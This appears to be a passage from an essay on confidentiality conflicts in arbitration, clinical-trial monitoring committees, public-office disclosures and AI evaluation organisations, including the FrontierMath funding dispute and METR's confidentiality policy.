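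Such a summary can be no more accurate than the arbitrator's understanding of the cases. The words "a different aspect" suggested little overlap, but Chubb's written defences to the two claims turned out to be substantially similar. Rokison may not have known this when he wrote the statement, and Transocean could not check it.

The court also protected the people whose secrets an arbitrator partly reveals. Under paragraph 102, a party that receives such a disclosure may use it only to judge whether the arbitrator is impartial and suitable. This duty arises in equity, without a signed agreement, because the party knows that the information comes from a confidential relationship and why the arbitrator is sharing it.

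Transocean could not, for example, have told the press that Chubb was fighting another Deepwater Horizon claim. The duty of confidentiality would be much harder to enforce if Transocean used the information privately. If it had negotiated with Chubb, it could hardly have forgotten that another policyholder was claiming over the same disaster.

### Why the court did not remove Rokison

Rokison had broken a legal duty to disclose, but that did not settle whether he should be removed. The court assessed the duty as of December 2015, when he took the Transocean case. It assessed removal as of January 2017, when the High Court heard Halliburton's application, because the 1996 Act allows removal if circumstances "exist" that justify doubts about an arbitrator's impartiality.

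By January 2017 the imagined observer would have known several things in the arbitrator's favour. The law on disclosure had been unclear. The Transocean case had started about six months after Halliburton's, which may explain why he thought to warn only Transocean. That case was also likely to end on the preliminary point, without argument about whether Transocean's settlement was reasonable, so Chubb would gain no advantage. The judges saw nothing improper in his fee from the second appointment, and no sign that he resented Halliburton's challenge.

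The lower courts had also relied on the arbitrator's reputation for integrity. The Supreme Court thought this would often deserve only limited weight, since foreign parties may know little about an English arbitrator. In *Case Comment*, Bamforth and Foley (2020) welcome this change because the earlier approach risked holding less experienced arbitrators to a higher standard of disclosure.

Lord Hodge accepted that the observer might well have seen a real possibility of bias in December 2015. Rokison therefore benefited from how long Halliburton took to find out, which was partly the result of his own silence. This is uncomfortable, but the alternative is to remove arbitrators over risks that have since disappeared and make the parties pay for the resulting delay.

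An innocent explanation will not always excuse a failure to disclose. Dias describes *Almazeedi v Penner* (2018), in which a retired English judge sat in the Cayman Islands on a case involving Qatari state interests. He had not disclosed that he had also been made a judge of a court in Qatar. The Privy Council accepted that he had meant no harm, but held that he should not have heard the case without telling the parties.

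### The International Bar Association's guidelines

The International Bar Association (IBA), a worldwide organisation of lawyers, publishes guidelines on arbitrators' conflicts of interest. The guidelines are not binding by themselves, but courts and arbitrators often consult them. Under General Standard 3(e) of the current version, IBA (2024), an arbitrator who finds that she should disclose something but that professional secrecy or conduct rules forbid it "should not accept the appointment, or should resign."

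Norton Rose Fulbright's *Given the green light* notes that this rule used to appear only in the guidance accompanying the standards. According to Jones Day's *International Bar Association Releases Updated Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest* (2024), many arbitrators already followed it.

The rule is close to the Supreme Court's, though less precise. It mentions professional rules but not private contracts. Hill Dickinson's *IBA Guidelines 2024* reads it as covering other confidentiality obligations too, which makes sense, because a party is just as badly off without a relevant fact when a contract keeps it secret. The rule also does not specify which of two overlapping appointments the arbitrator should give up. Under *Halliburton*, she should refuse the later one.

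In other respects the guidelines are stricter. Disclosure depends on how matters might look "in the eyes of the parties" rather than to a detached observer, and an arbitrator who is unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it. The same rules apply at every stage of the case.

### The Arbitration Act 2025

The UK Parliament has since put the duty to disclose into statute. The *Arbitration Act 2025* applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to arbitrations begun on or after August 1, 2025. Arbitrators, and people approached about an appointment, must disclose as soon as reasonably practical any circumstances that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about their impartiality. The duty extends to facts they ought reasonably to know, a point that *Halliburton* had left open.

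The government's explanatory notes to the *Arbitration Act 2025* (2025) describe this as codifying the general duty in *Halliburton*. They add that the parties cannot agree to dispense with the duty, whereas Lord Hodge had said they could. This restriction may change little in shipping and commodity arbitration. If everyone there accepts overlapping appointments as normal, one may not raise justifiable doubts, so there would be nothing to disclose.

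The Act has no provision on confidentiality. The reform came from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. *Reform of the 1996 Arbitration Act*, by 4-5 Gray's Inn Square, reports that the Commission chose to let the courts continue developing the law on confidentiality. The Supreme Court's rule on consent therefore presumably still applies. There is little reason to read the mandatory statutory duty as overriding a private promise of secrecy, because an arbitrator can comply with both by declining the second case.

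### Can one party force an arbitrator out?

Dias warned that unscrupulous parties would abuse the IBA's resignation rule. A party that wants to remove an arbitrator can allege that she has learned something relevant in another case. She may be able to disprove this only by describing that case, which she must not do. If she then has to resign, the accusation alone has removed her, and the other side loses an arbitrator it wanted to keep.

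Rokison's defence suggests that the difficulty is real. He told Halliburton that his work on the Transocean cases had consisted of two two-day hearings about the meaning of the policy, with evidence only on how the parties had made the insurance contracts. This helped to show that the cases did not overlap. It also arguably went beyond the general description that an arbitrator may give without consent, and the court did not discuss in its judgment whether Transocean had agreed to it. An arbitrator who was stricter about confidentiality might have been less able to defend herself.

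Still, an accusation alone does not require an arbitrator to step down under either set of rules. Standard 3(e) applies when the arbitrator herself finds that she ought to disclose something. An English court will remove her only if the objective observer would see a real possibility of bias. Rokison stayed despite Halliburton's demands. The IBA guidelines also require a party to object within 30 days of learning the facts, and they presume that the party knows whatever a reasonable enquiry would have shown. Homburger's *The 2024 Revision of the IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest* predicts that this will discourage parties from saving objections for later.

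There is little evidence on how often parties abuse challenges. Dias cites figures from the London Court of International Arbitration, which registered more than 1,600 cases between 2010 and 2017. It heard challenges to arbitrators in fewer than 2% of them, and only a fifth of those challenges succeeded. The figures do not show how many arbitrators resigned under pressure before anyone ruled on a challenge. When the Supreme Court asked whether a legal duty to disclose would lead to more challenges, nobody could supply data.

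An arbitrator can avoid much of the problem by asking for consent before she accepts the second case. If the parties refuse, she turns the case down, and nobody loses an arbitrator who has already started work. The party common to both cases cannot exploit the need for consent either. If Chubb had offered Rokison the Transocean case and forbidden him to mention it to Halliburton, he would have had to refuse the offer. An arbitrator can also decline when both cases are so secret that asking for consent in one would reveal the other, since she can usually do so without giving a reason.

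The overlap may emerge only after both cases are under way, perhaps because a party adds a new argument. If the arbitrator then resigns, the parties may have to repeat hearings with someone new. Leaving the later case may not help, because she cannot forget what she has heard in it. The IBA's explanation of its standards acknowledges the practical difficulty but makes no exception for late resignations. Under the 2025 Act, she is not liable for resigning unless doing so was unreasonable.

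### Does the rule reward silence?

An arbitrator who cannot get consent to disclose an overlapping case loses a paid appointment if she takes the duty to disclose seriously, but keeps both cases if she says nothing. Because arbitrations are private, the other side may never find out, and if it does, she can say that she made an honest mistake. Dias doubted that anyone could prove otherwise and concluded that breaching the duty carried no penalty in practice.

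Lord Hodge replied that a failure to disclose counts against the arbitrator when a court decides whether to remove her. Even if the court did not remove her, he said, it might make her pay some of the legal costs. Under the 2025 Act, however, a court can now order an arbitrator to pay the costs of an application to remove her only if she acted in bad faith. Parliament wanted arbitrators to make firm decisions without fear of disappointed parties, but the change also gives careless arbitrators less reason to disclose.

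She still risks losing her fees if a court removes her, and after *Halliburton* she can no longer plead that the law was unclear. The Supreme Court also named Rokison, whom the lower courts had kept anonymous, and held that protecting his reputation did not justify keeping his name secret. Publicity may deter arbitrators who depend on repeat appointments more than a costs order would.

All these deterrents depend on someone discovering the second case. Parties can also make it easier for an arbitrator to meet her duty to disclose by agreeing, when they appoint her, on what she may tell people in other cases about theirs. In the advance waivers mentioned in the IBA guidelines, parties instead accept possible future conflicts before they know what those are. Such waivers do not end the arbitrator's duty to disclose.

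## Experts on drug-trial and government panels

An arbitrator who cannot get consent to disclose an overlapping case can turn that case down. But experts who oversee two drug trials have often accepted both appointments before either trial has produced anything to disclose. If they later withhold one trial's confidential information from the other, patients may be harmed. Governments face a milder version of this problem when they ask officials and expert advisers to declare who they have worked for.

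### What a data monitoring committee knows

In a trial of a new drug, one group of patients typically receives the drug and another receives a placebo or an older treatment. During the trial, a data monitoring committee (also called a data and safety monitoring board) compares the two groups' results and advises the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, whether to continue, change or stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), describes committees with as few as three members. Most committees consist of doctors and at least one statistician.

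Usually only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see these comparisons. A sponsor that knew the early results could adjust the trial to make success more likely, and doctors who knew them might change which patients they enrolled. In a 2013 trial of the anti-obesity drug Contrave, a small team at the company had permission to see early results so that it could apply for approval. The results suggested, rightly or wrongly, that Contrave was among the best heart drugs ever made. *Assessing the legal duty to use or disclose interim data* (Eckstein, 2019) reports that the results leaked to more than 100 people.

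This secrecy can work against the patients in the trial. Eckstein describes a trial that began in 1992 to test whether tamoxifen, already sold to treat breast cancer, could also prevent it. Almost 14,000 women at high risk enrolled, and half received a placebo. When the committee first saw the results in March 1995, 70 women on placebo had developed breast cancer, compared with 36 on tamoxifen. Two years later the committee had very strong evidence that the drug roughly halved the risk, but let the trial run for another year to learn about long-term side effects. Many of the women on placebo would probably have left and asked their doctors for tamoxifen if they had known.

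The tamoxifen committee had a duty to be candid with the sponsors, and it kept information secret for the sake of the trial that both were running. The duties of candor and secrecy conflict more sharply when the secret information comes from a different trial.

### Serving on two committees

Suppose a cardiologist sits on the committees overseeing two companies' trials of similar drugs. In the first trial, she sees that several patients on the drug have had liver failure. The second committee then discusses two cases of liver failure in its own trial, and her colleagues attribute them to chance. What she saw in the first trial gives her good reason to doubt this, but she learned it in confidence.

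If she tells the second committee, she reveals results that even the first company has not seen, but if she says nothing, the committee may leave patients on a dangerous drug. If she recused herself, the committee would lose the member best able to recognise the danger. Voting to stop the trial without explaining why would mean using the first company's secret.

Consent is also harder to get than it was for arbitrators. The first company can release her from secrecy, but it is not supposed to know the results either. If she asks for permission to share a safety finding, the company learns that there is one, so her request could damage the first trial even if the company refused.

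She can, however, try to get the first committee to recommend that the company warn patients, change the dose or stop the trial. US regulations require a sponsor to tell the FDA and the doctors running its trials promptly about significant new risks. The FDA may then know something that the second committee does not, and in its 2006 guidance it raises the possibility of passing on such information in rare, urgent cases. This route suits a clear harm, but is less useful when the first trial's cases are worrying only when considered alongside the second trial's.

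The 2006 guidance recommends that sponsors identify and disclose any member's service on other committees for "the same, related or competing products." This is close to the third level of disclosure, because it shows which other trial the member owes secrecy to. The timing is also right, because there may be no results for anyone to guess when she is appointed, whereas a sudden recusal during a discussion of liver failure could reveal the secret. But the recommendation does not cover what she should do once she learns something relevant.

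FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace the earlier guidance, recommends that a committee's charter, the document setting out how it operates, include procedures for "identifying and considering" concurrent service. The draft drops the earlier reference to disclosing such service, although a sponsor would still need to know about an appointment to consider it.

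The draft also tightens the financial rules in a way that may conflict with the charter provision, which assumes that some members will serve on committees for competing products. Under the draft, apart from their pay for serving on the committee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. Read strictly, this would exclude anyone whom a competitor pays to sit on its own committee. The FDA may not have meant to count such pay as a financial tie, but the wording is unclear. A strict rule would prevent many conflicts of duties, but it would also exclude some of the most experienced people.

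The FDA's replacement for its 2006 guidance was still a draft at the end of July 2026, when the research services company Advarra discussed it in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026). Until the FDA finalises the draft, the 2006 guidance remains the agency's position.

### Should committees share early results?

The cardiologist's problem would largely disappear if the two committees could share their results. Dixon and Lagakos, who had occasionally faced this question on committees themselves, considered it in *Should data and safety monitoring boards share confidential interim data?* (2000). They imagined two similar trials running at once. If the first trial's statistician finds results that would justify stopping it early, should its committee ask to see the second trial's results before deciding?

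Dixon and Lagakos concluded that committees should, in most cases, use only information that is already public in some form, even when a second trial's results bear on the same question. They thought that sharing results was incompatible with the independence of the two trials, and that researchers should combine the evidence after each team has analysed and presented its own.

Scientists trust a result more when a second trial reaches it independently. If the first committee stops its trial partly because of the second trial's results, the two trials confirm each other less strongly, since an error or chance finding in one can affect the other.

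Early results are also unreliable. When a drug does nothing, a single test at the common standard has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If a committee applies that standard five times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false finding rises to about 14%. Committees therefore usually demand much stronger evidence before they stop a trial early for success. Results that a committee shares because they look striking are especially likely to be partly due to chance.

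These arguments are stronger against sharing evidence of benefit than against sharing evidence of harm. Regulators want independent confirmation that a drug works, but patients gain little from waiting for two trials to show separately that it injures people. The FDA accepts that a committee should usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. But a false alarm can also hurt later patients by ending a trial of a drug that would have helped them.

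Sharing results can also prevent false alarms. A worrying pattern in a small trial may disappear when the committee sees results from a larger one, and a committee that has only its own results may stop its trial too soon. Dixon and Lagakos's conclusion therefore protects the trials better than the people in them. They allowed for exceptions, and they had fewer concerns about sharing unpublished results from a trial that had finished enrolling patients.

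The 2006 guidance permits sharing in rare situations, when a committee is considering stopping a trial early but the reasons are ambiguous. Its example is a safety problem that seems biologically implausible. Both committees would typically need their sponsors' express consent. For the cardiologist, asking for consent has the drawback already described.

In its 2024 draft, the FDA focuses on related trials within one development programme and no longer mentions both sponsors' consent. It warns that sharing information may cause confidentiality problems and recommends that the charter cover how committees can share it when their members are not exactly the same. A sponsor could then consent before anyone has seen a result. The draft is less helpful when the trials belong to competitors, who have little reason to write compatible charters.

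### The newborn oxygen trials

The best-documented attempt at sharing involved trials in very premature babies. Doctors knew that too much oxygen could blind these babies and suspected that too little could kill them. Researchers in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand ran five similar trials comparing higher and lower oxygen levels. No single trial was large enough to settle the question, so the researchers planned from the start to combine their final results.

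The UK committee's charter gave it the right to share confidential information. In *Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science* (Chalmers, Altman and colleagues, 2013), the committee's members recount that their chair wrote to the other committees in July 2006 to propose cooperation and received no reply for more than three years.

In 2009 the American team privately sent the others its results, which showed more deaths at the lower oxygen level. The difference was only just statistically significant. Each committee whose trial was still enrolling babies compared the American results with its own and found no reason to stop. Many doctors remained worried, and in June 2010 the head of the UK trial asked what the combined evidence showed.

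The chair of the Canadian committee agreed to a confidential analysis of all the trials' data. By August he wanted only his committee's statistician to do it, and in November the committee running the Canadian trial refused to release the data at all. It thought the risk of revealing deaths prematurely outweighed any benefit. The Canadian trial had already enrolled all the babies it needed, so sharing the data could no longer affect its enrollment, but the British and Australasian trials were still enrolling.

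Their two committees went ahead without Canada and combined their data with the published American results. The analysis strongly suggested that more babies survived at the higher oxygen level. Each committee passed it to the people running its trial, and both trials stopped enrolling.

This is good evidence that combining results can show a harm that separate reviews miss. It does not prove that an earlier exchange would have saved babies, because the trials had collected more data by the time of the joint analysis. The account also comes from the people who wanted to share the results. The Canadian researchers' fear of a leak was reasonable, especially because some hospitals had already left the trials over the American results. But they had a weaker case for refusing than researchers who were still enrolling patients would have had, and they left the other committees to decide without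 relevant evidence that already existed.

The Canadian committee's chair had been willing to share the information, but those running the trial controlled it and overruled him. A committee member may believe that patients need the information and still lack the authority to release it.

### Agreements to share

Committees have shared results in several other trials. Chalmers and colleagues cite three trials of surgery for severe strokes, all of which stopped enrolling patients after the committees pooled their data. In two trials of HIV drugs, the committees exchanged their main results in confidence after seeing a worrying trend in one trial, and the combined figures reassured them enough to continue.

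Some researchers now agree on terms for sharing results before their trials start. For three trials of the antidepressant fluoxetine in stroke patients, *The FOCUS, AFFINITY and EFFECTS trials studying the effect(s) of fluoxetine* provides that the chair of one trial's committee should confer with the other two chairs if the results cause concern. The chairs have discretion to exchange reports and ask for a combined analysis. Because they are expected to confer when results cause concern, any contact between them may signal a problem.

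A Canadian-led COVID-19 trial avoided that signal. Under *Post-exposure prophylaxis against SARS-CoV-2 in close contacts of confirmed COVID-19 cases (CORIPREV)*, the trial's committee and those of closely related trials were to send each other their confidential reports after every meeting. Because the exchange was routine, nobody could infer anything from it. It was part of a World Health Organization effort to coordinate COVID-19 trials. *Moving fast but going slow* credits the exchange of preliminary reports with helping several trials of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to continue after a paper in *The Lancet* had held them up.

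Arrangements for sharing data can come too late if they are made during a trial. In July 2020, researchers at Vanderbilt University began asking teams running trials of plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients to pool their data. *Securely sharing DSMB reports to speed decision making* (Dilts, Harrell and colleagues, 2022) describes how a separate team would combine the figures, so that no trial team had to give its results directly to another. Committee members would sign a confidentiality agreement and read the combined report in a closed meeting, without being able to download it.

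Four trials joined the effort to combine data, but only one committee received a combined report while its trial was still running. The contract for another trial's data took 11 weeks to conclude, and in that time the trial's committee recommended stopping it because the treatment was unlikely to prove effective. The data agreement with Johns Hopkins University, which ran the other two trials, also came too late for a combined report to be useful.

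The committee members who gave feedback found the safety data most useful and the data on whether patients recovered least useful. This fits the view that the case for sharing is strongest for data on harms. The members also warned that doctors in the different trials must have looked for the same side effects with the same care. Otherwise, a drug could seem more dangerous in one trial only because its doctors recorded more of them.

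Advance agreements to share early results still appear to be uncommon. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, examined 13 charters, all of which protected the confidentiality of early results. Only one, for a large British COVID-19 trial, expressly allowed the committee to share them with similar trials. The sample was small and limited to charters the researchers could obtain, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

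The same British charter was the only one that expressly mentioned indemnity, a promise by the sponsor to cover members' legal costs or liability. A member who breaks secrecy to protect patients in another trial may therefore have to bear the legal consequences alone. But when Eckstein searched for American cases about failures to act on or disclose early trial results, she found that judges widely deferred to the practice of keeping those results confidential. Nobody had yet sued a monitoring committee for such a failure. Members therefore have a legal incentive to stay silent unless their charter permits them to speak.

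### Public officials with confidential clients

Governments usually deal with secrecy through declaration forms, which officials fill in before anyone knows which decisions will matter to their former clients. Officials name these clients on the forms but don't disclose the clients' secrets. For a consultant or lawyer, though, even a client's name may be confidential.

In the United States, the Ethics in Government Act requires senior federal officials to file public financial reports. In her first report, an unelected official must name every source other than the federal government that paid her more than $5,000 for her services in either of the two previous calendar years, and briefly describe the work. She need not list her firm's clients if only her colleagues served them.

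The Act exempts information that is confidential because of a "privileged relationship, established by law". A lawyer whose professional rules forbid her to name a client can rely on this exemption. The words "established by law" suggest that an ordinary nondisclosure agreement is not enough, since otherwise any consultant could avoid the rule by promising her clients anonymity.

The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the reports, has read the exception somewhat more generously. In its guidance, the Office accepts a written confidentiality agreement if the adviser and client made it when she was hired and it expressly forbids her to name the client. These conditions prevent an official from keeping an awkward client off the form by signing an agreement after her nomination, but a consultant who expects to enter government can still include such a clause in all her contracts.

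An official who withholds a client's name is still bound by federal ethics rules. She should normally stay out of a matter if someone she served within the past year is a party to it and a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless her agency authorises her to take part. If nobody else knows who the client is, only she can tell when the rule applies.

Many outside experts on federal advisory committees file a different report, which goes to agency ethics officials and is not made public. This can make it easier for an expert to get a client's consent to be named, because a company that objects to appearing in a public register may not mind one official knowing its name. The official can then check the committee's agenda for conflicts, but the public has to trust that she does.

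Members of the UK House of Commons must register their outside earnings. The House's 2023 guide sets the threshold at £100 for a single payment, or more than £300 in total from the same source in a calendar year. A 2009 House resolution requires members to name whoever paid them, except where this would breach "any legal or established professional duty of privacy or confidentiality".

The British exception is worded more broadly than the American one. A contract creates a legal duty, so a member could argue that an ordinary nondisclosure agreement is enough to invoke it. But the exception covers only the payer's name and address, so a barrister who sits in Parliament must still register the payment and the kind of work she did for it. Voters get roughly the second level of disclosure, and they cannot tell whether her confidential client will benefit from her vote.

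The American rule on naming clients covers only unelected officials, so it does not apply to members of Congress. Its fee threshold is high enough to exclude small jobs. But an adviser's loyalty may not depend on the size of the fee, and a fee threshold would also miss an expert who works unpaid under a strict promise of secrecy.

### The EU's scientific panel on AI

Many AI researchers do unpaid work under a promise of secrecy, such as testing a company's unreleased model or reading its internal safety plans. The European Union draws on such people for the scientific panel of independent experts created under its AI Act. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, on matters such as how to evaluate these models and which of them pose systemic risks. The Commission's March 2025 implementing regulation on the panel's organisation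 allows for up to 60 members.

Article 68 of the Act requires the Commission to choose experts who are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

Under Article 68, members must also keep what they learn on the panel confidential. Article 78 protects trade secrets and other sensitive material that people obtain while applying the Act. A member who sees one company's test results therefore cannot share them with another company she advises.

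Article 68 does not address secrecy that a member already owes to an AI lab. It does not define an "interest" or mention nondisclosure agreements, and it has no exception for confidential relationships, unlike the American and British rules. How much an expert must declare therefore depends on the Commission's more detailed requirements and on how the AI Office applies them.

An expert who currently does paid work for a lab would struggle to show that she is independent of it, whatever her contract says about secrecy. The harder case is an academic who once tested a lab's model without pay and signed a nondisclosure agreement. She has no financial interest to declare and may think of herself as independent, but the agreement might prevent her from speaking freely when the panel discusses that model.

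The purpose of Article 68 suggests that she should declare her relationship with the lab. The AI Office cannot manage a conflict it does not know about, and omitting the lab would mislead the public about her independence. The third level of disclosure, which covers the lab's name, the dates and the general nature of the work, would usually be enough, and she would not have to reveal what she learned.

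If her agreement forbids her to reveal that it exists, she cannot publish even its existence without the lab's consent. She should ask for consent before she applies and, if the lab refuses, not join the panel. The reasoning behind the arbitrators' rule applies here too, though the Act does not state this requirement. The drawback could be considerable, because labs could keep well-informed critics off the panel by refusing consent, and the experts who know most about the leading models are the most likely to have signed such agreements.

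A declaration also does not free her to share what she knows. Under Article 90, the panel can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, but the alert must describe the facts and give reasons. If her suspicion comes from the confidential test, she cannot supply those facts unless the lab consents or a law on reporting dangers overrides her agreement.

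The panel can also seek the information under Article 91 by asking the Commission to request documents from the company that makes the model. The Commission can do so where access is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. The company would then disclose its own secret. But the panel must substantiate its request, so it needs grounds that other members can see, such as published research or a reported incident. A member who steers her colleagues towards the right question because of what she saw in the lab's test may already be using the secret she promised to keep.

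## Evaluators under contract to AI labs

Organisations that test AI models for a living may have confidentiality agreements with several labs at once, while many AI researchers will sign only one or two. A lab can refuse to show an external evaluator its unreleased models or internal records, so it can demand secrecy in return for access. The evaluator may then have to withhold facts that matter to its own contributors, to the public, or to another lab it works with. Two nonprofits, Epoch AI and METR, have published enough about their arrangements for readers to compare how they handled these conflicts.

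### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which were unpublished so that models could not have learned the answers in training. The best existing models solved about 2% of them. The paper presenting FrontierMath did not name OpenAI as the benchmark's funder.

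On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's link to the benchmark emerged the same day, in a footnote to a revised version of Epoch's paper. The footnote thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers.

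Many of the mathematicians still knew nothing about OpenAI's role. They had signed nondisclosure agreements covering the problems, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their work. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained online that the contributors had not been told. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said that OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

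Within days, Epoch published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it receives only the problems.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
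- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked for this before the November announcement, but received it only ahead of the o3 launch in December.

### What the contract let Epoch disclose

Besiroglu at first suggested that the contract had left Epoch no choice. But Epoch later said that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from saying that the sponsor was an AI company.

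In that case Epoch could have made a limited disclosure at the second level by telling every contributor what kind of sponsor it had, without naming the sponsor. Shivon Zilis probably did not have that option on OpenAI's board. Epoch had permission to give this vague description but did not give it consistently. It admitted that many contributors were unaware of the sponsorship and that it should have communicated with them more systematically.

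Someone who says "my contract forbids me to tell you" should be able to point to the words that forbid it and say what she may still disclose, because people easily treat a promise to conceal one fact as a promise to conceal everything connected with it.

If contributors had been told that an unnamed AI company was paying, mathematicians who did not want to help any such company could have declined, but those who objected to OpenAI in particular would not have known to. Both groups would also have wanted to know that the sponsor would own the problems and see most of the answers, because a company with that access can use a benchmark to measure its own models during development. Besiroglu said that the contract also prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's access to the data. If Epoch could not mention even an unnamed sponsor's access, contributors who were told only that there was a "sponsor"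 might have thought that the company was just providing money.

Epoch probably had no legal duty to tell the mathematicians any of this, since its client was OpenAI and the mathematicians were people it had hired. But it was asking them to keep the problems secret without telling them that an AI company would have the problems too, so they had a strong claim to an explanation before they agreed to take part.

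Epoch had its best chance to avoid the conflict before it signed the contract. Besiroglu later said it should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership from the start. In November, Epoch could also have delayed the announcement until OpenAI answered its request. It went ahead with the announcement without OpenAI's consent to disclosure, which an arbitrator could not have done, and so let OpenAI decide when the public would learn who had paid for the test.

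### What a contributor had guessed

At least one contributor, the mathematician Lionel Levine, had worked out much of the secret. In a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, he wrote that anyone "reading between the lines" could tell from the beginning that there was an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. He thought the project would do less than his other research to improve AI safety relative to AI capabilities. He drafted an email pulling out but never sent it, and later decided he had been right to stay.

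Levine's account weakens one possible defence of Epoch's silence, which is that contributors told only of "an AI company" would have worked out that it was OpenAI. Some could guess the name anyway, so the vague description would have done OpenAI little harm and would mainly have helped those who had not guessed. His account also shows that contributors who know about a sponsor do not always leave, though he was speaking only for himself.

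### The withheld solutions

The secrecy also made OpenAI's result harder to believe. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he thought o3's result was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI had given only a verbal promise not to train its models on the benchmark.

Besiroglu's apology said that an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set of problems would allow independent checks. Epoch then revealed in a fuller statement that the set was still unfinished and that OpenAI would receive the problems, though not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this made the check worthless, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems in advance. OpenAI's rivals could not see the problems without OpenAI's permission.

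Romer was right that withholding only the answers gave weak protection, although he had no evidence that OpenAI planned to get around it. Epoch used a stronger arrangement for Tier 4, a later set of 50 still harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on tests of several models, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions.

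OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once over two runs. Five of those eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, so the model solved a quarter of the unseen problems but only about a ninth of the 28 that OpenAI had seen. If seeing the answers had helped the model, one would expect it to do better on the problems OpenAI had seen. The numbers are small and concern a later model than o3, so they cannot settle the original dispute. Outsiders can make this comparison only because Epoch now publishes who has access to what.

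### What Epoch has changed

Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now does much of this routinely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's results page, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its main donors and its work with companies, including three projects with OpenAI and others with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It gives amounts for most donations but not for company contracts, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

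In July 2026 Epoch AI launched a separate benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, which it owns outright. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, anyone may buy access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. OpenAI still has a commercial relationship with Epoch, but contributors and competitors can find out about it, and competitors can buy the same access.

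A public commitment of this kind also makes consent easier to obtain, because a company that approaches Epoch now knows that Epoch intends to disclose the arrangement. Parties who choose certain arbitration rules similarly know that an arbitrator may have to mention their case. If the company insists on anonymity, Epoch can refuse the work before it has recruited anyone.

### METR's confidentiality policy

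While Epoch's difficulty came from one company's wish to stay anonymous, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has to keep the secrets of several competitors. It studies whether AI models could cause serious harm by acting on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests carried out in partnership with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

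METR published an outline of its confidentiality policy in February 2026. The policy sorts information into six levels, ranging from public information to information that only a small group inside METR can see. It covers METR's relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding, as well as technical secrets. Staff start the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so that nobody has to remember how sensitive something is.

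METR's strictest rules cover unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may see the model's output or know its capabilities, its maker and the testing schedule. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its maker the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows the company's name. They also work on a secret copy of METR's testing code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

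Separating the staff limits the damage from a leak and means fewer people know the secrets of two rival labs. But METR as an organisation still has the conflict. Arthur Andersen's Denver staff had not seen the promise about prices that its Swiss office held. Similarly, a METR researcher testing one lab's model may not know that a colleague has seen the same fault in another lab's model. The lab then goes without that information, even though nobody deliberately withheld it.

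### Information revealed by exclusion

In its policy, METR warns staff not to confirm that they *don't* have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose a reporter knows that METR is testing an unreleased model from one of four labs and asks about each in turn. If a researcher truthfully says no to the first three and declines to comment on the fourth, she has identified the lab.

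A reporter can do just as well by asking about a single lab repeatedly. A researcher who says "no" in May and June but "I can't discuss that" in July has revealed that something changed. She can protect the secret only by giving the same answer every time, including when she has nothing to hide.

Limited disclosure can itself reveal part of a secret. If a board member normally declares no conflict but one day says she cannot answer, her colleagues learn that a secret exists and roughly when it arose. If that day's agenda has only one unusual item, they may also learn what the secret concerns. Some COVID-19 trials avoided a similar problem by having their monitoring committees exchange reports after every meeting, which made contact routine.

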